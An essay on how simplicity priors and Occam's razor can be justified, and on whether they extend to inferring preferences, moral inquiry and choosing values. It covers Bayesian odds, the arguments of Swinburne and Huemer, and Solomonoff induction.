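# Justifying simplicity priors, and whether Occam's razor transfers from facts to values

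## What a simplicity prior is, and three questions about values

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", although Aristotle had a similar maxim and Newton later included another in his rules for reasoning about nature. As the philosopher Elliott Sober recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys turned the maxim into a claim about probability in 1921 by proposing that simpler equations should start out with higher probabilities than complex ones. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution of this kind, which gives simpler hypotheses more credence before anyone has considered the evidence.

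Most of the debate about Occam's razor concerns facts, such as the orbits of planets or the causes of a disease. But people also appeal to simplicity when working out what somebody wants, what morality requires, or what to care about. The reasons that support the razor in physics may not support it for these questions.

### Many curves through three points

Suppose three measurements give y = 1 at x = 0, y = 3 at x = 1 and y = 5 at x = 2. The straight line y = 1 + 2x passes through all three points. So does the cubic curve y = 1 + 2x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at each measured point. The two differ at every other value of x. At x = 3, for example, the line gives 7 and the cubic gives 13. Multiplying the added term by any other nonzero number gives another curve that fits the data perfectly but makes different predictions. The wave y = 1 + 2x + sin(πx) also fits, since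 it matches the line at every whole number and differs from it only in between.

A fourth measurement of 7 at x = 3 would rule out the cubic, but not the wave or the curves made by adding a multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the line. Infinitely many curves would still fit, however many measurements we added.

Philosophers call this predicament underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an everyday example. A shopper spends exactly $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, which would cost $12, but could have bought eight apples and one orange, or six apples and two oranges. This underdetermination is temporary, because looking in the bag would show what the shopper bought. Similarly, a measurement at x = 2.5 would distinguish the line, which gives 6, from the wave, which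 gives 7. Other cases may be permanent, because two hypotheses might predict the same result for every possible observation. If one of them still deserves more credence than the other, the observations can't be the reason.

### How a prior and the evidence combine

Bayes' rule states how much credence each hypothesis should have once the evidence is in. For comparing two rivals the most convenient version is the odds form. Write S for a simple hypothesis, C for a complex one and E for the evidence:

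P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [P(S) / P(C)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | C)]

The left side is the odds of S against C after the evidence. The first factor on the right is the odds before the evidence, which come from the prior. The second is the ratio of their likelihoods, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes this ratio as measuring how far one hypothesis "surpasses" the other "as a predictor of the data".

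Suppose the simple hypothesis has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the complex one has a prior of 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million. The odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the simple hypothesis. If both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If the evidence is instead 2,000 times more likely under the complex hypothesis, the odds become 1,024 / 2,000, or about 0.51, which favours the complex hypothesis by nearly two to one. If these are the only two candidates, the complex hypothesis then has a probability of about 66%.

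A simplicity prior gives the simpler hypothesis a head start, and evidence can overcome even a large one quickly. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the complex hypothesis, bring odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the simpler one down to even. This is why scientists can often disagree about priors and still reach similar conclusions. When the rivals are permanently underdetermined, however, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible observation, so the odds never change. Which hypothesis to favour then depends entirely on the case for the prior.

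According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, Jeffreys proposed one way to set such priors. He writes a law as a differential equation, adds its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients to get k, and gives the law a prior of 2⁻ᵏ. The law that an object stays put, ds/dt = 0, has k = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and a prior of 1/8. The law that it moves at a steady speed, d²s/dt² = 0, has k = 4 and a prior of 1/16.

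Karl Popper found a flaw in applying this idea to whole families of curves. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so if the true curve is a line, it is also a parabola in this broad sense. A claim can never be more probable than something it entails, so the true curve cannot be more likely to be a line than a parabola. Counting only curves with a nonzero squared term as parabolas fixes this, because no curve then belongs to both families.

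The same care matters outside mathematics. "There are electrons" is at least as probable as "there are electrons and unicorns" because it claims less, whether or not we prefer simplicity. That preference matters only when someone claims that there are electrons and *no* unicorns. Sober calls saying nothing about unicorns the razor of silence and denying that they exist the razor of denial, and only the razor of denial needs a justification.

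### What people count when they count simplicity

Jeffreys counted features of an equation. Others count different things, and the counts often disagree.

Many philosophers measure a theory's simplicity by how many entities, or kinds of entity, it posits. Others measure it by the number and conciseness of the theory's principles. These measures can conflict. In the 1840s, astronomers could not make the orbit of Uranus fit Newton's laws with the planets they knew. Adams and Leverrier posited an eighth planet, Neptune, which added an entity but left the laws unchanged. Without it, astronomers would have needed more complicated laws.

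Statisticians usually measure a model's simplicity by counting its free parameters, the numbers that have to be estimated from the data. A model here is a family of specific hypotheses. For example, "the relation is a straight line" is a model with two free parameters, the slope and the intercept. A theory of circular orbits has fewer free parameters than a theory of elliptical orbits, even though both include the same number of planets.

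Computer scientists' standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object on a chosen universal machine. This measure can also rank hypotheses differently than a count of their parameters does. In Gregor Mendel's experiments with pea plants, the ratio of dominant to recessive traits averaged 2.98 to 1, and he supposed that the true ratio was 3 to 1. Both hypotheses contain one number, but "3" is shorter to write than "2.98".

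These disagreements are at least as sharp when the theories are about minds. Psychological egoism is the theory that all of a person's ultimate desires concern their own good. It posits fewer kinds of ultimate desire than the theory that people also ultimately desire the good of others. But to explain why a man helps his neighbour, the egoist has to assume he also believes that helping will somehow benefit him. Sober points out that egoism is simpler in desires but more complicated in beliefs, so which theory is simpler depends on what one counts.

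Both sides of a dispute about chimpanzees can also appeal to Occam's razor. In one set of experiments, the experimenters took food away whenever they saw or heard a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees switched to ways of reaching that the experimenters could not detect. The chimpanzees may form beliefs about what people see, or they may only have learned rules about how people behave. The second view posits no beliefs about other minds, but its defenders need different rules for different experiments, while a single hypothesis about mind-reading covers them all.

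Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* defines a simple moral theory as one that has few foundational principles and uses few basic moral concepts. By this definition, utilitarianism is very simple because it has a single principle, the principle of utility. W. D. Ross's view is far less simple, since he recognised many separate duties with no deeper principle to unify them.

### Truth, prediction and convenience

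People who recommend simplicity also disagree about what it is good for. The strongest claim is that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. A weaker claim is that they predict better, and the weakest is that they are easier to use.

Only the claim about truth is by itself a reason for a simplicity prior, and it has strong critics. In *Occam's Razor* (2016), a notebook page he still updates, Shalizi says the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true "seems flat-out contradicted by experience".

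Better prediction is a separate question from truth, because a false model can predict well. Suppose a relation curves slightly, and we have only a few noisy measurements. A parabola fitted to them will partly fit the noise, so a straight line may predict the next measurement better even though the relation is not straight. Sober describes this as a general pattern in which researchers can make a theory fit their existing data perfectly by making it complicated enough, but such models often fail on new data. How far this holds is now in dispute, and Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues reopen the question in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* in light of recent successes with very complex models.

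A theory that is easy to grasp and calculate with is convenient, and some people also find it beautiful. Neither quality is evidence that the theory is true. Someone who cares only about convenience can use the straight line every day while giving it no more credence than the curve.

Some defences of simplicity as a method of inquiry fit none of these claims neatly. Shalizi favours Kevin Kelly's proposal that inquirers who stick to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reach the truth faster, whether or not the truth is simple, though he finds some of the definitions behind the theorems less than compelling. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, likewise defends a rule for trading fit against simplicity without assuming that the world is simple or basing the rule on taste.

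### Three questions about values

Suppose Anna tells her father every week that she will visit on Sunday, but most Sundays she stays home. Her behavior raises at least three questions about values, which are easy to confuse.

Working out what Anna wants is a problem of *preference inference*. She may want to see her father but give in to tiredness when the day comes, or she may not want to see him and promise only to end the phone call. The evidence is her behaviour, which includes what she says. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person with two unknowns: a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which is the rule, rational or not, that turns the reward function into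 behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. A sincere but weak-willed Anna and an insincere but effective one may do exactly the same things every Sunday, so watching her for another year might not help.

Whether Anna does wrong is a question for *moral inquiry*, the attempt to find out what is morally true. Moral inquiry presupposes moral realism in Zhao's broad sense, the view that there are moral truths in a demanding sense, whether or not they depend on minds. The evidence is our judgments about cases, such as that breaking a promise is wrong or that exhaustion can excuse it. A moral theory has to fit these judgments much as a curve has to fit its points, and the judgments, like measurements, can be mistaken. For example, people tend to call a policy safe when told it has a 90% chance of success and risky when told it has a 10% chance of failure. These are the same odds,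 so at least one of the judgments must be mistaken.

The third question, *value choice*, arises if there are no moral truths to find. If Anna comes to believe this, she still has to decide whether to be someone who keeps such promises, and whether to live by a few general principles or by a patchwork of particular loyalties. It is much less clear what could count as evidence here, because there is no moral fact for the evidence to bear on. Anna can learn about herself, such as which principles she could live with and which she would resent, but this gives her reasons for a choice and does not make any set of values more probable. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whom Zhao quotes, gave this kind of reason when he attributed his own pursuit of general principles to a wish to be "whole and interconnected in my person".

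Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, Anna may owe her father a visit that she does not want to make. Even if she thinks there are no moral truths, there is still a fact about what she wants.

### Why the razor has no single answer

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, argues that we need to know why simplicity counts in favour of a theory before we can know when it does, and so before we can ask whether Occam's razor applies to values. Suppose your computer and your lamp go off at the same moment. A power failure would explain it, and so would a computer crash together with a burnt-out bulb. The power failure is the simpler explanation and clearly the better one, because it accounts for the coincidence in timing. Now suppose you left both running, went away for six months and came home to find both off. There is no longer a coincidence in timing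 to explain. The power failure is still the simpler explanation, but it would have to have happened just before your return, whereas the bulb and the computer had six months in which to fail. The two separate faults are now more likely, and Huemer sees no reason to give the power failure extra credit for being simple.

Sober reaches a similar view by another route. He holds that simplicity may be reasonable in different fields for unrelated reasons. According to a review of his 2015 book *Ockham's Razors* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks every appeal to simplicity must be judged by some independent standard and rests on assumptions about its particular context.

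Huemer took four accounts of why simplicity is a virtue in science and tested each on two disputes in metaphysics, whether the mind is physical and whether properties such as redness exist in their own right. He concluded that none of the four carried over naturally. We should likewise test each justification on each question about values, because the premises fail for different questions. An argument from better prediction needs new observations on which the rivals disagree, and the two Annas may never provide one. An argument that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true needs something for them to be true of, which moral inquiry has if realism is right but value choice lacks. Convenience doesn't depend on truth, so it might still give Anna a reason to live by a short list of principles, but it isn't evidence about whether she wants to see her father.

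## Arguments from track record, normalisation and counting

The shortest defence of a simplicity prior is that it needs no further support. The Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne takes this view. In a 1997 lecture quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says it is "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for truth". We can know an a priori principle without relying on experience. Other defenders try to derive a preference for simplicity from the success of science, from the rule that probabilities sum to 1, or from the large number of complex hypotheses.

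### Simplicity as a basic principle

As Adolf Grünbaum reports in *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007), Swinburne claims that the simplest of several theories is the most likely to be true if they have equal scope, make the observations equally probable and fit equally well with background knowledge. Scope is how much a theory claims about the world, and how precisely. For Swinburne, a simple theory posits few entities and few properties, of few kinds, with mathematically simple relations between them.

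His argument has three premises:

1. For any body of evidence, infinitely many theories fit it equally well, and some of them make completely different predictions.
2. We are nevertheless justified in trusting some of these predictions over others.
3. Only simplicity could justify this, because every other criterion leaves infinitely many theories tied.

It follows that simplicity is evidence of truth. Swinburne (2012) concludes in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse* that without it "we can make no inferences beyond our evidence".

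Swinburne (2010), in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, imagines a rival to general relativity. The rival agrees with general relativity about everything astronomers have observed so far, but adds that stars will start to behave differently once the galaxies reach a certain average distance apart, which will happen tomorrow. No physicist would take the rival seriously. Swinburne says this is because general relativity is simpler, since it has one set of equations and the rival has two. Anyone who rejects this appeal to simplicity needs another reason to dismiss the rival.

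Another of his examples is less convincing. Suppose we find three pages of a philosophical argument in similar handwriting. One person may have written all three. Or three philosophers with similar handwriting may have independently written out the same argument, and only the first page of one text, the second page of another and the third page of the last survived. A single author is clearly more probable, but we can conclude that from knowing such coincidences are rare, without a basic principle about simplicity.

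Göhner, Kaiser and Suhm (2008), in *Is Simplicity an Adequate Criterion of Theory Choice?*, argue that background theories guide much of the theory choice that Swinburne attributes to simplicity. A theory with five chemical elements is simpler than one with 118, but chemists who already have reason to expect many elements should choose the one with 118. Swinburne can reply that combining the 118-element theory with everything else chemists believe gives a simpler overall picture. Göhner and colleagues accept that overall simplicity and fit with background theories select the same theories, but deny that fit is therefore just a form of simplicity. Physicists also use accepted theories to design detectors and decide which results matter, and they do so without comparing simplicity.

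This is a fair description of how scientists choose between theories, but it doesn't remove the need for Swinburne's principle. As Swinburne points out, every background theory has strange rivals that fit past observations equally well but make different predictions about the future. Fit with accepted theories can favour general relativity only if we already have a reason to prefer the accepted theories to these rivals.

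A more serious problem is that the argument makes a good case only for having some preference among theories that doesn't come from the evidence. To show that this should be a preference for simplicity, Swinburne relies on our confidence in particular judgments, such as the one about general relativity. Someone who doesn't share that confidence gets no further reason to prefer simplicity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it can be difficult to tell an a priori defence from no defence at all. The principle also doesn't specify how much extra credence a simpler theory deserves, or how to weigh fewer laws against simpler ones.

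Swinburne applies his principle to human purposes as well as to physics. If someone writes the first chapter of a book and then the second, he thinks we should attribute to them the single purpose of writing the book, rather than two separate purposes. If we accept his principle, it would therefore apply directly to preference inference.

### The record of science

We might instead argue that simplicity has earned our trust. Huemer sets out this argument in five steps:

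1. Scientists have been very good at discovering truths.
2. The best explanation is that scientific methods tend to lead to the truth.
3. So these methods probably do tend to lead to the truth.
4. Preferring simpler theories is a central part of these methods.
5. So simplicity is probably a sign of truth.

The obvious objection is that this argument is circular. We know that many scientific predictions have come true, but infinitely many false theories would have made the same predictions. We seem to need a preference for simplicity already to conclude that scientists found the true theory rather than one of these. The second step is also circular if simplicity is part of what makes an explanation the best. Even a perfect record would not show that simple theories will keep succeeding, because "simple theories succeed until 2050 and fail afterwards" fits the record as well as "simple theories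 succeed".

Huemer mentions two possible replies, without deciding whether they work. One is that we might avoid the circularity by using one kind of simplicity to defend another. For example, we could rely on the elegance of laws when judging which theories succeeded, then use those successes to justify positing few entities. But we would still need a reason to trust elegance.

The other reply appeals to externalism, the view that a reliable method can give us knowledge even if we can't show that it is reliable. If simplicity leads to truth, scientists know that their theories are true and can use this knowledge as a premise, which could make their confidence legitimate. But this reply doesn't help people who are unsure whether simplicity is reliable, because they can't tell whether scientists have this knowledge.

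The track record is also harder to interpret than the argument suggests. People often cite special relativity, which eliminated the ether, the supposed medium for light. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rival theory's defenders had patched it to fit the data, and that it implied motion relative to the ether was undetectable. With these other defects in the rival theory, we can't tell how much of relativity's success to credit to its having fewer entities.

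A dispute about the distribution of species is a better test. Regions separated by natural barriers tend to have different species. Darwin and Wallace explained this by the gradual spread of species into new areas, followed by natural selection. Their opponents posited extra geological entities, such as ancient land bridges, and in the 1950s Croizat appealed to the movement of continents. On the evidence then available, these theories were less parsimonious and not clearly better in other ways. Geologists later established that the continents do move. The case shows that leaving out an extra mechanism can be a mistake, though not that Darwin and Wallace were wrong about how species spread. Chemistry has similar cases. For example, oxygen molecules contain two atoms, where one would have been simpler.

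There may also be a simpler explanation for any good record that simple theories have. *Against Occam's Razor*, an online post, suggests that simple models succeed largely because they are easy to work with, so people can try many of them quickly. Suppose scientists test 900 simple theories and 100 complex ones, and 10% of each group turn out to be right. The history books will contain 90 simple successes and 10 complex ones, even though a simple theory was no more likely to be right. To support the fifth step, we would need to know how often each kind of theory succeeded when tried. We would still want to know why simplicity worked, which, as Huemer points out, the argument does not explain.

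### Why probabilities must shrink eventually

The normalisation argument avoids circularity by using no facts about the past. Huemer calls it the boundary asymmetry account and traces it to Harold Jeffreys. Complexity has a minimum but no maximum, because a theory cannot posit fewer than zero entities but it is always possible to posit one more.

Suppose that complexity comes in levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Cᵢ be the proposition that the true theory has complexity i. If there is exactly one true theory, exactly one of these propositions is true, so their probabilities must sum to 1:

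P(C₁) + P(C₂) + P(C₃) + … = 1

The levels can't all have the same probability, because the total must be 1. If each had probability one in a million, the first two million would add up to 2, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. The probabilities must therefore approach zero as complexity increases.

The natural example is a prior of 1/2ⁱ, which gives the levels probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But many other priors sum to 1. The right-hand column below shows one that rises to a peak at level 3, drops to 0.15 at level 4 and then halves at each further level.

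| Complexity level | Prior of 1/2ⁱ | Prior with a peak at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.075 |
| All higher levels together | 0.03125 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

With the peaked prior, the true theory is four times as likely to be at level 3 as at level 1. This breaks no rule of probability. Both priors give little probability to the levels above 10, about 0.1% in total with the first prior and 0.2% with the second.

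In general, for any positive number ε, there is a level N such that the levels above N have a total probability below ε. This is because the running total of the probabilities approaches 1 as we add up the levels, so at some level N it passes 1 − ε, leaving less than ε for the rest. But N can be enormous, and the result doesn't limit how we rank the levels below it, so the most probable level could be level one million.

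Huemer suggests that a steadily falling prior is still more natural, because a peak at level 3 raises the question of what is special about level 3. This is reasonable, but it goes beyond the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. The speed of a steady fall is also arbitrary. A prior that starts at 0.001 and shrinks by 0.1% at each level also sums to 1, and it makes level 1 only about 1.001 times as probable as level 2. A commenter on the LessWrong post *is simplicity truth indicative* asks whether anything rules out such a tiny bias, and the normalisation argument does not.

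The tail result doesn't require us to put hypotheses in order of simplicity. Suppose there is one hypothesis at each level of complexity, and we list them in blocks of a thousand, reversing the order within each block so that the first runs from complexity 1,000 down to 1. If the hypothesis in place n gets a prior of 1/2ⁿ, the hypothesis of complexity 1,000 has a probability of 1/2, and the simplest has 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Within each block, more complex hypotheses are more probable. The probabilities still sum to 1, so hypotheses far down the list get almost nothing. In the comments on *A Proof of Occam's Razor*, another LessWrong post, Richard Kennaway points out that this happens with every assignment of probabilities to an infinite series of exclusive hypotheses.

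*Is simplicity truth indicative* replies that no reshuffling can avoid simplicity altogether. Each simple hypothesis must come somewhere in the list, and infinitely many hypotheses that are more complex must come after it. In the reversed list, for example, every hypothesis of complexity above one million still comes after the first million places.

This is correct as long as there are only finitely many hypotheses at each level, but the same argument applies to irrelevant properties, such as how often the letter "e" occurs in the shortest English statement of a theory. This number also has a minimum and no maximum, so the probability that the true theory's statement contains more than N e's also approaches zero as N increases, but that is no reason to prefer theories with fewer e's.

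In practice, scientists compare a limited number of theories. A commenter on *Against Occam's Razor* notes that people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and that a prior over those could favour complexity as strongly as we like. So the counting argument gives no reason to prefer the line to the cubic in the last section's example.

It also depends on having a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. "There are electrons" and "there are protons" can both be true, so their probabilities don't have to sum to 1. And if the unknown is a number between 0 and 1, we can spread our credence evenly over the interval without favouring any part of it. One way to get a suitable list is to consider only hypotheses that we could write as computer programs. *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) makes a restriction of this kind, covering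 all models expressible in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any program. This makes the hypotheses countable, but we still have to decide how quickly their probabilities should fall.

### When complex hypotheses outnumber simple ones

The numerousness argument gives a more useful result, because it also applies to finite lists. Suppose a detective has 20 suspects for a burglary and gives 50% credence to there being one culprit and 50% to there being two. There are 20 single suspects and 190 pairs. If the detective divides each 50% equally, each single suspect gets 2.5% and each pair gets about 0.26%. A specific one-person theory is then more than nine times as probable as a specific two-person theory, although the detective considered one culprit no more likely than two.

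Huemer states the general argument in terms of levels of complexity. If each level is equally likely to contain the truth, and higher levels contain more theories, then simpler theories are more probable on average. He finds it plausible that complex theories are more numerous, since every new entity we posit gives us more to theorise about.

The levels don't have to be equally likely. Suppose the detective finds two sets of footprints and becomes 80% confident that there were two burglars. Each single suspect now has a probability of 1%, and each pair has about 0.42%. The one-person theories remain ahead until the detective is more than about 90% confident that there were two burglars. In general, simple theories are individually more probable on average whenever

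P(simple group) / number of simple theories > P(complex group) / number of complex theories

So people who favour simple theories don't have to believe that the world is simple. As Huemer points out, they can even think it is probably complex, if there are enough complex theories. The peaked prior in the table can be reconciled with favouring simple theories in the same way. If there are 10 theories at level 1, 100 at level 2, 1,000 at level 3 and so on, each theory gets 1% at level 1, 0.2% at level 2 and 0.04% at level 3. Level 3 still has the highest total probability, but individual theories become less probable at each successive level.

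The numerousness argument gives no advantage to the simpler answer, however, if the question is only how many burglars there were. After finding the footprints, the detective should bet on two burglars, even though any specific pair is less probable than any one suspect acting alone.

### Equal credence for broad theories

The detective started by dividing credence between "one burglar" and "two burglars", and only then between particular suspects. A prior with this structure is called hierarchical. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, another online post, recommends this approach for science in general. At the top are broad theories about what the world fundamentally contains, such as Ptolemy's theory that everything moves in circles around the Earth. Below each are its variants, which fill in details such as the sizes of the orbits. If h is a variant of theory T, its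 prior is

P(h) = P(T) × P(h | T)

Suppose two broad theories each get a probability of 1/2, one with 10 variants and the other with 1,000. If we divide each half equally among the variants, each variant of the simpler theory gets 5% and each variant of the more complex one gets 0.05%. This approach uses only the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal credence when we have no reason to favour any of them. It is an attractive feature that we need not assume simple theories deserve more credence, but Huemer puts more weight on a different account, in which simpler theories gain their advantage from the evidence and not from the prior.

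But the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on what we count as one possibility. If the detective treats all 210 accounts of the burglary as separate theories, each gets 1/210, so simplicity no longer makes a single suspect more probable than a pair. The probability that there was only one burglar falls from 50% to about 9.5%. A stranger division could even reverse the preference. If the detective treats one particular pair as a broad theory of its own, and everything else as its rival, that pair starts with a probability of 50%.

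The sensible division isn't always obvious. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* uses the example of Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory and Copernicus's Sun-centred one, which could count as two broad theories or as two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. Suppose their only rival is the theory that planets move in ellipses. If all three count as broad theories, each gets a probability of 1/3. If the two circular theories count as one, they get 1/4 each and the elliptical theory gets 1/2. This regrouping raises the odds of ellipses against Copernicus from even to two to one without any new evidence about the planets.

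The post proposes applying the principle of indifference to the properties of the most fundamental things in a theory, such as the positions and momenta of particles. Its author expects that reasonable ways of dividing up theories will still agree on a lot, but concedes that this may be wrong. The expectation is plausible for physics, since physicists often agree about which properties are fundamental. The proposal works less well if there are infinitely many broad theories, because we then can't give them all the same positive probability. We would need a prior that falls off at some rate, and the principle of indifference doesn't determine that rate.

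### What the arguments take for granted

The track-record argument depends on a record of successes that someone has checked without already favouring simple theories. Successful predictions provide at least part of such a record for factual claims. For claims about what people want or what morality requires, we would first have to say what would count as a checked success.

The normalisation argument presupposes an infinite list of rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. We could make such a list for what Anna wants when she promises to visit her father and then stays home. But the hypothesis that she was sincere but weak-willed and the hypothesis that she was insincere would both come fairly early in any sensible list. The argument constrains only the tail of the list, so it would not help us choose between them.

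The numerousness argument, including its hierarchical version, assumes that there is a natural way to divide up the possibilities. Suppose there are three accounts in which Anna wants to visit but fails to, because she is tired, forgetful or anxious, and one in which she doesn't want to visit. The probability that she wants to visit is 50% if we first divide our credence equally between her wanting to and not wanting to, but 75% if we give the four accounts equal credence.

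## Solomonoff induction and what it justifies

The normalisation argument requires a list of rival hypotheses and doesn't determine how quickly their probabilities should fall. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a method that specifies both. His hypotheses are computer programs that make predictions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability.

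This method, now known as Solomonoff induction, comes with proofs that it predicts well. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that it solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. The proofs are sound, but it is much less clear that they justify preferring simple hypotheses.

### Predicting one bit at a time

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time, using the bits so far to give a probability to each possible next bit. Many questions fit this form, such as whether it will rain each day, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that we can turn any problem of inductive inference into a sequence prediction problem.

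A hypothesis about the sequence is a probability measure, a rule μ that gives a probability to every finite sequence of bits. It has to satisfy two conditions:

μ(empty sequence) = 1

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

Here x0 means the sequence x followed by a 0. The second condition holds because whatever starts with x must continue with 0 or 1. The hypothesis that the bits are flips of a fair coin gives every sequence of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The hypothesis that the bits are the binary digits of π gives a probability of 1 to each opening stretch of those digits and 0 to every other sequence. Given a measure μ, the predicted probability that x continues with a 1 is μ(x1) / μ(x).

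A measure is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy we like. Both of these examples are computable. Since every program is a finite string of symbols, there are only countably many computable measures, and we can label them μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on.

We score predictions with the usual measure, log loss, which is −log₂ p for a predictor that gave probability p to the bit that arrived. A predictor loses 1 bit if it gave that outcome 50%, 2 bits if it gave it 25%, and nothing if it gave it 100%. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to μ(x), so the total loss over a sequence x is −log₂ μ(x).

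### Weighting hypotheses by program length

Solomonoff's predictor is a weighted average of all the hypotheses, which statisticians call a mixture:

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

The weights are positive, add up to at most 1, and serve as the prior. As bits arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave those bits the most probability.

So far the weights could be anything. Solomonoff's proposal makes them depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print 0 a million times. Most sequences have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one sequence in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

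The same idea applies to hypotheses. A hypothesis μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) uses this form of the prior.

These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. Suppose we generate bits by flipping a coin. The probability that the bits start with a particular 5-bit program is 2⁻⁵. Since they can start with at most one complete program, the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1.

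We can also define a sequence's prior probability as the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits from coin flips, will produce output beginning with that sequence. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a sequence then gains probability both from having short programs and from having many programs.

To see how the mixture makes predictions, suppose there are only three hypotheses, with the program lengths below, and the first ten bits are all 0.

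| Hypothesis | Program length | Weight | Probability of ten 0s | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | 0.00012 |
| Ten 0s, then always 1 | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 0.0039 |

The numbers in the last column add up to about 0.2540. The part that goes to another 0 is the full share of "Always 0" plus half of the fair coin's share, or about 0.2501. The mixture therefore gives another 0 a probability of 0.2501 / 0.2540, or about 98.4%.

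### Why the mixture can't fall far behind

No term in the mixture is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x) for every sequence x

Mathematicians call this property dominance. If we take logarithms and reverse the signs, it becomes

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and −log₂ μᵢ(x) is the total loss of hypothesis i. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this bound holds for every sequence, whatever its length or source.

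A hypothesis with a 100-bit program has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the mixture's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most 100 bits. Over a million predictions, that is at most 0.0001 bits per prediction on average. If the hypothesis predicts every bit correctly with certainty, it loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total. The mixture loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of 50% or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

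The limit is much less useful at the start. Someone who answers 50% every time also loses exactly 100 bits over the first 100 predictions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mixture will do better over that stretch. If the best hypothesis takes 10,000 bits to write down, the theorem may guarantee nothing useful until well over 10,000 bits have arrived.

A second theorem, consistency, concerns whether the predictions become correct. Suppose that one of the hypotheses, μᵢ, really does generate the sequence. Then, with probability 1,

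ξ(next bit | bits so far) − μᵢ(next bit | bits so far) → 0

If the sequence comes from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the mixture's probability for heads approaches 70%. This happens with probability 1, so it can fail only on freak sequences, such as one where the coin lands tails forever. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the convergence is also fast. The expected excess loss, summed over the infinite sequence, is at most −log₂ w(i).

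Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, calls these two kinds of success reliability and optimality. A reliable predictor does well whatever process generates the data, and an optimal one does about as well as any other predictor could. Consistency establishes reliability only if a computable process generates the data, and we have no proof that nature is computable. The limit on excess loss holds whatever nature is like, but only relative to computable predictors. This restriction seems easier to accept, since any method we could use is presumably computable.

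### What changes with the machine

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. The invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose a 500-bit interpreter lets machine V run every program written for machine U. Adding the interpreter to the front of a U-program turns it into a V-program, so nothing is more than 500 bits more complex on V than on U. Since any universal machine can imitate any other, for every pair of machines there is a constant c such that

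|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

If changing the machine changes a string's complexity by at most 500 bits, then the complexity per bit of a million-bit string changes by at most 0.0005. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine also changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant.

But this constant can be as large as we like. The theorem concerns two fixed machines and a growing sequence. Sterkenburg points out that if we instead fix the sequence and then choose the machines, we can make the difference in complexity any size we like.

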